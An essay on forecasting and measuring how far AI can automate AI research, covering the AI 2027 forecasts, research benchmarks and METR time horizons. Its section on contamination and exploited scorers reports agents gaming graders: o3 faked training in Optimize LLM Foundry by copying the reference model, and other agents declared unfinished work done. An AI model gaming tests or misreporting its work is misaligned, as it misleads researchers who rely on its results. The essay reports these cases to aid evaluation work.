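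Psychologists have found similar blind spots in other settings. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When they removed several main branches, people gave "all other problems" a higher probability, but the increase was much smaller than the probability given to those branches in the full diagram. A related error is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when similar ones have overrun. They picture the steps they have planned and forget most of what could interrupt them. Breaking a vague task into parts usually makes the estimate longer and more realistic, but the estimate still omits any part that nobody thinks of.

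### How much an omission costs

If a list covers 90% of the hours in a research project and AI does everything on it instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The limit is fivefold with 80% coverage and twentyfold with 95%. Someone who believed the list was complete would have predicted no limit.

The omission is also hard to notice before AI takes over the listed tasks, because the unlisted work takes only four hours of a 40-hour week, scattered among meetings, messages and small repairs. Once AI does the rest, the unlisted work accounts for all the remaining time. This is one reason people discover new bottlenecks only after removing the old ones.

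Lists of abilities need a different calculation, because a forecaster can be right to feel confident about each ability and still be wrong to expect all of them. Suppose research without human help takes ten abilities, and a forecaster thinks AI has a 90% chance of having each one by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that it has all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If research turns out to need five more abilities with the same odds, the probability falls to about 21%.

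Assuming independence is pessimistic, because the same advances in training often improve many abilities at once. If all ten abilities always arrived together, the probability of having them all would stay at 90%. The calculation also applies only where AI has to work alone, since people working with AI can supply an ability it lacks.

### Adding up the gaps in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the forecasts behind it, puts numbers on a list like this to try to estimate when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. Such an AI would do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 agents per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The definition doesn't include choosing what to work on.

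The forecasters began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and extrapolated that AI would match roughly the best human performance on eight hours' work in 2026. They then listed what that AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would close each gap. The AI first had to handle coding projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and tests to check its work. Next it had to do the same in a codebase of more than 500,000 lines, and then with no tests and only a vague description of the goal. They also added time for gaps they had not thought of. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made separate estimates.

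| Gap | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

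These median estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The allowance for unlisted gaps lengthens their listed totals by 15%, 10% and 25% respectively. The sums only roughly reflect the forecasts, because each estimate had a long tail of much later outcomes and the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development. Their simulations gave median dates of 2028, 2027 and 2032 respectively. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps. The same correlation among the ten abilities in the earlier example would raise the chance of having them all from 35% to about 69%.

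Lifland and Jurkovic had data on longer tasks and falling costs, but they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. For feedback, they looked at how much worse agents do on RE-Bench when they can't make several attempts and keep the best one. Lifland acknowledged that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but that its practical effect was smaller than he would have expected. He added that he might be underrating work that is "hard to even describe as 'tasks'". Nobody can calculate an allowance for such work, so the last row's entry is a guess about how wrong the other rows are.

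FutureSearch helped write the forecast and liked its method, but its members thought several gaps were much larger, for reasons Schwarz gives in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. The biggest disagreement was over feedback. He argues that if a person needs six months to do a piece of software work, researchers may need about as long to produce training examples of it or to check an AI's attempt. FutureSearch also allowed about ten months more for unforeseen difficulties, which it thought would most likely involve coordination among agents.

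Randaly's objection in *Comments on AI 2027* also applies to the longer estimates. People have poor intuitions about what a task requires, so they tend to discover more gaps once AI closes the ones on a list. There was no particular reason to trust this set of gaps, which omitted the ability to come up with new ideas. Companies also train their models towards benchmarks, so abilities that no benchmark covers will lag behind.

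One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that a superhuman coder does not much need new ideas and that AI could already produce them to some extent. The forecaster added that with earlier benchmarks it had usually been clearer that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding, but conceded that people had once expected a machine that mastered chess to have general intelligence. The first point is fair, given how the forecast defined its target. But that narrow target requires only a short list of abilities and leaves people to choose the experiments, so the forecast covers less of research than the scenario's readers might assume.

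The authors have since changed their approach. Lifland's revision of May 2025, which allowed more for diminishing returns to research, moved the median of his gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030. For its 2026 forecasts, the group starts from other measures and gives most weight to coding uplift. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives a simple calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that the present uplift is two and thinks the excess over one doubles every five months. To reach an uplift of 20, which he takes to mark an "automated coder", the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. An automated coder is somewhat weaker than a superhuman coder, but a company that had one would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

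Unlike a list, this approach can account for missing abilities that nobody has named, because engineers' uplift is lower if they lose time to those gaps. But the present uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while staff at Anthropic estimate theirs at about four. The extrapolation also assumes that no new bottleneck will slow the trend.

Experience so far suggests that the AI 2027 forecasters were right to worry about omissions, though they do not seem to have been far off. In 2025 Lifland put his overall median at 2030, later than his model's, because of things the model might have missed, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. The forecasters judge that AI progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. But according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder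 moved earlier in that quarter, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### When a list asks for too much

A list drawn from human work can also include tasks or abilities that AI does not need. Denain, Kwon and Ho give the example of writing a memo that summarises the main findings. People need memos because they cannot read one another's notes in full, but AI agents may have other ways to share what they know. In a footnote, Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI will make progress in ways that do not resemble current human research. A list of human tasks would miss such progress.

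Some tasks become less necessary when AI does a different task well, without anyone having to build an AI for them. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and that one team stopped the sessions.

AI can also make up for a weak ability with a strong one. FutureSearch's forecasters noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times. An agent that can try many small changes has less need to predict which one will work. But much of the agents' success came from minor adjustments to the starting settings. Trial and error also depends on quick feedback that takes little compute, so it is a poor substitute for judgement when a single trial takes a week on thousands of chips.

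Other requirements may exist only because people are involved. One of Owen's interviewees doubted that automating coding would help research much, since researchers learn what they need for the next hypothesis by writing the code themselves. If AI also formed the next hypothesis, the research would no longer depend on a person having that understanding. Both the understanding and the memo would still matter to anyone responsible for overseeing the research. Someone forecasting the speed of research might therefore reasonably leave both off the list, while someone studying human control would want to keep them.

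A list of what AI must do to replace people in today's research process probably leaves some things out, because people forget much of what they do. If the process can change, the more likely error is including things AI wouldn't need. The evidence for omissions is stronger so far, because forecasters and companies have already run into bottlenecks that earlier lists left out, while research done in an entirely different way is still mostly hypothetical.

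### The 2024 forecast two years on

Owen's interviewees were forecasting five years ahead, and a little over two of those years have passed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September report, gives agents' success rates on different kinds of research work. These rates allow a partial test of the interviewees' forecast.

The interviewees' expectations about implementation fit the data well. They thought monitoring training runs would be among the easier jobs to automate, and agents now complete 79% of monitoring tasks on their own. They were less sure about organising large training runs and making existing systems more efficient. The nearest categories in OpenAI's data are launching training runs, where agents succeed 35% of the time, and writing code for the systems that serve models to users, where they succeed 25% of the time. Even monitoring is not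 fully automated, because someone still has to notice when the agent fails.

The contrast between implementation and the rest of research looks weaker. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), agents succeeded in 58% of analysis tasks between August and October but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. All eight interviewees had expected coding to be easier than analysis. The figures do not quite refute that expectation, because researchers choose what to delegate. They may give agents routine charts and comparisons but keep surprising results for themselves, and they may delegate harder programming because they trust agents with it. Infobae reports that OpenAI itself warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise in success rates.

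The interviewees thought that ideas would be the last part of research AI would reach, and their forecast held until very recently. When OpenAI asked its researchers about GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was human but had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. These accounts are recollections about a few ideas at one company.

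AI still lacks some of the abilities named as missing in 2024. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with tasks that include research judgement, experiment planning and producing reliable results, and researchers still have to correct work that appears finished. Judgement may be improving faster than this suggests. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement, though only on tasks whose answers can be checked.

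The two most optimistic interviewees appear to have forecast the extent of automation most accurately. They expected agents to carry out experiments from plain descriptions by 2029. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The forecast that humans would still supply the ideas has almost three years left, but Infobae reports that an OpenAI researcher expressed "no confidence" to the company that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

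## Benchmarks that give agents set research tasks

OpenAI's success rates depend on what its researchers choose to delegate. A benchmark instead gives every model the same tasks under the same conditions. Human experts can attempt the tasks too, which shows whether a model does better or worse than they do. But pieces of research that work as a test are hard to find.

### How RE-Bench works

METR published RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) in November 2024. It consists of seven tasks, which METR calls environments. Some require the agent to make a program run faster, and others to reduce a model's errors or raise its success rate.

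In the Optimize LLM Foundry environment, the agent receives a working script that fine-tunes a small language model (trains an existing model further on new data). The agent has to make the script finish as quickly as possible without changing what it does. It gets a computer with several graphics processors (GPUs), a command line for editing and running code, and a scoring program it can run at any time. The program times the script and compares the trained model with one the original script produced. If the two models differ too much, the attempt doesn't count.

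The seven environments measure different things, so METR converts every result to a common scale. The starting program scores 0 and a strong solution written in advance by an expert scores 1. METR uses logarithms for running times, so each halving of the time adds the same amount to the score. For example, if the original script took eight minutes and the expert's solution took two, a four-minute script would score 0.5 and a one-minute script would score 1.5.

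In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview recorded in December 2024, METR's Neev Parikh explained how the team chose its tasks. They wanted people to score above zero fairly soon, because all-zero results are uninformative, but not to reach the maximum within eight hours. No task could need more than eight GPUs, since METR could not run tasks that needed a thousand. The team also ruled out tasks whose solutions a model might have memorised from online tutorials.

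For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and METR compared them with agents given the same amount of time. This was simpler than giving both the same budget, because experts cost much more per hour than agents did, and Parikh said that a fair comparison would have meant varying the spending on labour and on computing separately.

In METR's tests, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored about twice as high as the agents with 32. The experts achieved little in the first two hours because they were still working out what the task involved. The agents made progress almost at once but later got stuck in loops. METR obtained the 32-hour result by pooling separate attempts and keeping the best, so it doesn't show how one expert would score after 32 hours of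 work.

METR later added RE-Bench's tasks to the larger set it uses to estimate models' time horizons, so recent models seldom get a separate RE-Bench score. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it used other tasks. Scores on similar tests have risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the company's own automated research tasks.

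### Replicating papers, winning competitions and inventing methods

RE-Bench gives agents working code to improve. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can write the code for an experiment from its published description. The agent gets a paper from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference and may not look at its authors' code.

Each paper has a tree of requirements, written with one of its authors, because no single number can show whether someone has replicated the paper. At the lowest level, a requirement might be that a certain experiment has run, or that its result matches the paper's. The agent passes or fails each of these, and weighted averages at each level of the tree combine the marks into a total score. Before grading, the evaluators run the agent's code on a fresh machine so that agents can't earn marks by typing the expected numbers into a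 file. An AI model then grades the attempt, since a human expert would need tens of hours to do so. On submissions that people had also graded, the model agreed with them about 83% of the time.

The best model in that first test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people who had or were studying for machine learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. As on RE-Bench, the agent started faster, but it improved little after the first hour and the people overtook it after about a day. The scores also depended on how the evaluators set up the agent. Models often stopped early and declared the work finished or impossible. When Starace and colleagues prevented o1 from stopping early and told it to work in small steps, its average across all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%.

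*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) avoids the expense of recruiting experts by using 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given set of data. The rankings of the thousands of people who entered serve as the human baseline. The score is the share of competitions in which an agent would have won at least a bronze medal, which in the largest ones means finishing in the top 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 16.9% in 2024. The comparison with people is only approximate. Agents had 24 hours per competition while people often had weeks or months, but agents could use methods invented after the competition closed.

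None of these tests requires a new idea, but *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) does. It takes five papers that conferences singled out in 2025 and removes each paper's main contribution from its code, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods it was compared with. The agent has to invent a method that does better than the older ones, and the paper's own result serves as a rough upper limit.

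An agent running on GPT-5 beat the best older method in only 1 of 15 attempts. In that attempt it also beat the paper's own result, scoring 0.589 on the main measure against 0.463. The other two attempts at the same task did much worse, and extra time and money did not help on any of the tasks. Agents also kept returning to the same ideas. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones, and in more than 20 attempts, every method was a variation on one recipe under a different name.

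Garikaparthi and colleagues also told the agent the central idea of the missing method, to see whether it lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. It still failed to beat the older methods, and they concluded that carrying out the idea was the bigger obstacle. This is weak evidence, because the agent had only one attempt per task. The hint seems to have helped a good deal on one task, about how a model splits up text about materials. The agent reached 83% of the missing method's result with the hint, compared with 49% in its best attempt without it.

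An agent can reach a high percentage of the authors' result and still do worse than a method it already had. On the task about forgetting, the agent's best attempt was 80.4% accurate and the authors' method was 88.0% accurate, so the agent reached 91% of their result. But the best older method, which the agent already had, was 86.8% accurate. On RE-Bench's scale, where matching the starting point (here, the older method) scores 0 and matching the reference (the authors' method) scores 1, the agent would have scored about −5.

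The four benchmarks can be compared by how much of the research the agent has to do.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What it has to do | What a perfect or very high score would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | A goal, working code and a scoring program | Choose small experiments, write code and run it | AI can match experts on well-defined engineering tasks that take about a day |
| PaperBench | A question, a method and the expected results | Write the code, run it and check the results | AI can carry out a published experiment from its description |
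| MLE-bench | A question, clean data and a measure of success | Design, build and train a predictive model | AI can keep up with strong competitors at applied machine learning |
| ResearchGym | A question, data, code and older methods | Invent a method, then test and improve it | AI can reliably equal a good paper's advance on a problem that somebody else chose |

In all four benchmarks, the agent has to interpret results, but mostly to decide what to try next. It never chooses the research question or has to convince a colleague that the answer matters. If the project on near-duplicate documents were a task in one of these benchmarks, the agent would start after the team had decided to study duplicates and had picked a test of arithmetic.

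### What has to be left out of a test

Garikaparthi and colleagues used an AI model to extract details from 1,387 papers, then excluded theoretical work, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. They searched the remaining 90 by hand for tasks with an objective score, a reasonable running time and some room for invention, and kept five. MLE-bench uses 75 of the 5,673 competitions that had finished on Kaggle.

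These exclusions have good practical reasons, but each removes something that makes research hard. A machine can score a task only if the goal is set in advance. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their competitions provide clear problem statements, clean data and an agreed measure of success, and that real AI research often involves working these out. Tasks also have to be self-contained, so the agent doesn't have to share computers with other teams, ask a colleague why an old setting exists, or combine its work with theirs. They have to end within hours or days, which rules out questions that only a large training run can answer. A benchmark could include measuring the duplicate filter's effect on a small model, but not deciding whether to use the filter in the company's next large one.

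Companies' own tests have the same limits. OpenAI uses a version of the NanoGPT task in which an agent with one GPU has to train a small language model to a target quality as quickly as possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that success on this task doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and run training at the largest scale. METR has similar doubts about most tests of this kind, because agents might solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve algorithms that experts have already heavily optimised.

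The public NanoGPT competition is a harder test in that respect, because people have been improving on one another's records for some time. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR (2026) judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. Teams had built all four agents specially for such work.

METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, suggest how much the choice of tasks can matter. On a low-budget version of the NanoGPT competition, the model did markedly better than public models. It fell short of experts on the tasks that needed the most judgement: Sunlight, which required open-ended research and a written report, and a set of conceptual arguments. Someone who saw only the NanoGPT result would have thought much more highly of the model as a researcher. METR tentatively thinks that a significant part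 of AI research provides less feedback than the NanoGPT task.

### Saturation

Scores on the older benchmarks have risen quickly. *AI R&D Automation* reports that an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 reached 64.4% on MLE-bench in February 2026, nearly four times o1-preview's score from 16 months earlier. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce a paper's results using its original code, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Agents have further to go on PostTrainBench, where they try to improve an untuned language model. According to the same paper, the best agents raised scores by 25–28%, about half the 51% that companies' own engineers had achieved with those models.

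Companies have been retiring their internal tests for the same reason. Anthropic no longer gives much weight to its automated research tasks and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. OpenAI dropped one test, Monorepo-Bench, because it was becoming saturated, and another, OPQA, after finding that some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions. Scores on a test with such problems can level off well below 100%, which an outsider could mistake for a limit on the models' ability.

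OpenAI also rebuilt MLE-bench. The new version has 72 problems, with recent competitions replacing those that had become too easy or uninformative. Each solution is now scored by where it would rank among strong solutions that AI produced with extra computing time, instead of by its place in the Kaggle rankings. This separates models that would all win medals, but a score no longer shows how a model compares with people. OpenAI says the new version is closer to saturation than the original but more informative.

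How a company defines the score also affects how close a test appears to saturation. In OpenAI's NanoGPT task, the score is the share of training time saved, so a perfect score would require training to take no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast. Doubling the speed again would raise the score only to about 86%. Small gains near the top can therefore represent large improvements, which RE-Bench's logarithmic scale would show more clearly.

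Newer tests use problems from the companies' own past. OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of fixing 32 of the 41, which was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability for self-improvement. Anthropic's CoBench test gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from before its engineers had solved a problem. The model has to find the cause, and another model compares its answer with what the engineers found.

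These tests are more realistic than a Kaggle competition because the agent has to search a real company's disorganized material for what matters. But they include only problems that somebody noticed and eventually solved. Because the material is confidential, nobody outside the company can run the tests or check the grading. The results can be hard to interpret even inside the company. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on CoBench than the older Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff had found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have made shorter investigations with the same budget.

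### Contamination and exploited scorers

A model may do well on a task because it saw the solution during training, which evaluators call contamination. Kaggle's winners often publish their methods, and the code for most of PaperBench's papers is online. To look for contamination, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each Kaggle competition by how well it could predict the wording of the competition's web pages. They found no link between familiarity and success. They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of competitions with the new descriptions, compared with 8.5% with the originals.

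That is fairly reassuring about GPT-4o, but it is little evidence about later models, because the same solutions have had more time to enter their training data. An early version of GPT-4 could already reproduce rows from one well-known Kaggle dataset from memory.

The usual way to avoid testing models on work they have already seen is to use new tasks, but the tasks don't stay new for long. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 because the models they tested had probably not seen them. They also blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers and limited searches to pages from before October 2024. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 has training data up to June 2026. By then the five papers and discussion of their methods had been public for about a year or more, so a high score from such a model would be much weaker evidence that it could invent anything.

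Companies can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without showing it the answers. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had done this with tasks similar to the NanoGPT competition. The resulting skill would be real, but the score would overstate the model's ability at research it wasn't trained for.

Agents can also get a high score without doing the task. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that in Optimize LLM Foundry, one agent copied the reference model and altered it slightly instead of training a model, which passed every check with a training time of zero. METR had not expected this, and later models did it far more often. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scorer in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, including all 21 attempts at Optimize LLM Foundry.

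Evaluators now look for such tricks, usually with another AI model. In its shortened version of PostTrainBench, OpenAI gives zero to any attempt that its AI judge classifies as cheating, for example by training on the test questions. Starace and colleagues searched their agents' logs for banned websites and disqualified 10 of 646 attempts. In ResearchGym, an agent inspects the logs for changes to the scoring code or suspiciously perfect results. ResearchGym's designers improved this agent by planting tricks they already knew about, so it may be worse at spotting new ones.

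Exploitation inflates an agent's score if evaluators miss it. When they catch it and award zero, the score may be too low, because the agent might have solved the task honestly had the shortcut been closed. Exploitation is also evidence about how the agent would perform as a research assistant, since a researcher who relied on the faked result would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Tests of research judgement

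The benchmarks so far mostly test whether an agent can make progress on a problem somebody has already chosen. A few researchers have tried to test how well agents choose problems.

TastyBench, a small experiment from late 2025, tests whether a model can tell which research ideas will become influential. It started with 200 papers from early 2024, each with at least 20 citations, on using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to improve language models. It kept the 38 that proposed new training methods for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by citation velocity, the number of citations a paper gained per month over its first 15 months.

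A language model reduced each paper to a description of its central idea, with the results removed. Each model being tested compared two ideas at a time and chose which to pursue. The creators calculated a ranking from many of these choices, as chess ratings are calculated from games. The score was the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at the task, even when the instructions told them to predict citations. Longer descriptions barely helped. Gemini did better, with a correlation of 0.525, when it was given each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results.

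The creators concluded that the models did not have superhuman research judgement. They would not say that the models' judgement was worse than a person's, because no person had taken the test. Citations are also a poor measure of an idea's quality. Papers gain them for having famous authors, appearing at the right moment or providing software that others need. An idea that saves a company a tenth of its training costs may never gain any, because the company keeps it secret. Since every paper in the sample already had 20 citations, the models never had to distinguish a promising idea from one that failed, which is what a research team most needs to do.

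Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, judged research ideas by experimental results instead of citations. They collected pairs of ideas with the same purpose, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked language models to predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The test had 1,585 pairs, all published after their base model's training data ended. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 other pairs and able to look up earlier papers was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

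This is better evidence than TastyBench provides, because an experimental result is much closer to what a researcher wants to predict. It also shows that models can learn some of this skill from examples. But the experts scored no better than chance, so beating them doesn't show that a model has expert judgement. The short descriptions may have left out information that experts rely on, or experts may be poor at predicting results and compensate by noticing early when an experiment is going badly. All the ideas had also been good enough for somebody to test and publish. The trained system was 63.6% accurate on unpublished ideas, some of which came from an AI.

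In a 2026 test, agents with access to the open web had to turn the research questions behind two existing papers into work good enough for a leading AI conference. The papers' authors reviewed the results. The agents solved the engineering problems and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but they did not produce original research of the required standard, partly because they could not tell when a problem had been adequately solved.

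Judgement is hard to score mainly because nobody carries out the projects a researcher rejects. If a team studies duplicate documents and its model gains two points in arithmetic, that doesn't show whether another project would have gained five. An evaluator could run both projects only if they were small, and the most important choices in a large laboratory concern experiments too expensive to run just as a test.

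Success also depends on execution, so judging an idea by its outcome can mean rejecting a good one. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their agent the idea behind a successful paper on reinforcement learning, the agent described it correctly and wrote a sensible plan. But its code for generating training data never produced any, and the agent reached less than 2% of the paper's score.

Asking experts or AI judges for their opinions avoids these problems but creates others. Experts are expensive and often disagree. Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that agents can win over AI judges with superficial novelty, and that these judges' ratings correlate poorly with how ideas perform in experiments. One possible compromise, suggested in response to TastyBench, uses a model whose training ended just after researchers published a new defence against attacks on AI systems. An evaluator would ask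 the model how to defeat the defence and compare its proposal with the attack that later worked. This would reward proposals that anticipate the successful attack, but it would give no credit to good proposals that nobody tried.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still the easiest way to compare a new model with an old one. One attempt at a ResearchGym task costs $10–20 in model fees. PaperBench is among the more expensive benchmarks. One attempt at all 20 papers with o1 costs about $8,000, plus $66 per paper for grading, which is still a modest expense for a company that trains such models.

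Evaluators can also repeat a benchmark as often as their budget allows, which matters when results vary as much as they did on ResearchGym. The company Prime Intellect had 18 models make 153 attempts at a version of the NanoGPT competition, with some attempts lasting up to eight days. It doubts that the methods agents find this way would carry over to training real models, but several attempts per model at least help it tell whether a model scored higher through ability or chance. Benchmarks also give results early. METR had only ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, far too short a time to observe any effect on the pace of research.

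Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is informative, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite statement about what models can do. In MirrorCode, agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Models solved many of the early tasks while Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski was still developing the benchmark, including one that he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Some benchmarks last longer than people expect. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate.

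Burnham's argument is convincing only for the tested tasks. He makes the same qualification about GPQA, whose high scorers can certainly answer other questions of that type, though this doesn't show that they can do science.

Very low scores used to support stronger conclusions. In April 2025, the best agent scored 21.0% on PaperBench and most scored under 10%, so it was safe to say that no laboratory could rely on an AI working alone to replicate papers. Such an inference holds only if the work requires the tested ability and the evaluators tried hard to get good results. The near doubling of o1's score shows that this effort matters. The inference also applies only to AI working alone because, as Paleka argues, a model that can't finish a project may still speed up the people who can.

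Companies still use this argument with their newer tests. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, possibly much more, and it counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't replace them. If a later model passes 85%, Anthropic will no longer have that evidence, but the score won't prove that the model can replace the staff, because they also have to decide which problems are worth investigating.

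## Scores expressed in human time and money

A score of 85% on CoBench means little to anyone who has not seen its problems. METR has developed two measures in more familiar units, time and money. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its expenditure horizon is the budget that yields the same improvement whether it is spent on the model, working as an agent, or on human researchers.

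### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and includes the RE-Bench tasks. The shortest tasks involve little more than looking up a fact. Gary Marcus describes one of the longest in *The latest AI scaling graph*, which is to write a payment system that matches transactions across time zones and currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

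METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. About four people usually attempt each one, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated or used up its text allowance.

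The model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR describes the fall with a logistic curve,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds of success, by β.

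For Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Twelve hours is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings, so the slope β is 1.386 divided by 3.36, or about 0.41. A 40-hour task is 1.74 doublings longer than a 12-hour one, so the log-odds of success are −0.41 × 1.74, or about −0.72, which is a 33% chance.

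| Length of task for a person | Success rate implied for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 170 hours (about a working month) | 17% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because METR had hardly any tasks that long. The curve is also doubtful for very short tasks. It implies that Opus 4.6 would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 19 seconds, yet METR found in 2025 that much weaker models almost always succeeded on tasks of less than four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

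The slope also varies between models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 on the original tasks, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is a tenth. Opus 4.6 may be less predictable than its predecessors, failing some short tasks and completing some very long ones, but some of the difference may be chance. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one slope for all models predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes did. With a slope of 0.6 and the same 12-hour horizon, Opus 4.6 would have a 26% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

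A model can succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others of similar length. METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can easily check the work and start again would therefore gain from repeated attempts only on that last third.

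### The trend and its ceiling

METR's first estimates showed the 50% horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, gives shorter estimated doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of this apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks. On the old set, the same two figures were 165 and 109 days. Although neither model had changed, the new set cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, to under four minutes, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to more than three and a half hours. METR attributes these shifts to having added tasks without a strict rule for choosing them. Growth is exponential on both sets, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that, though they otherwise criticize the method.

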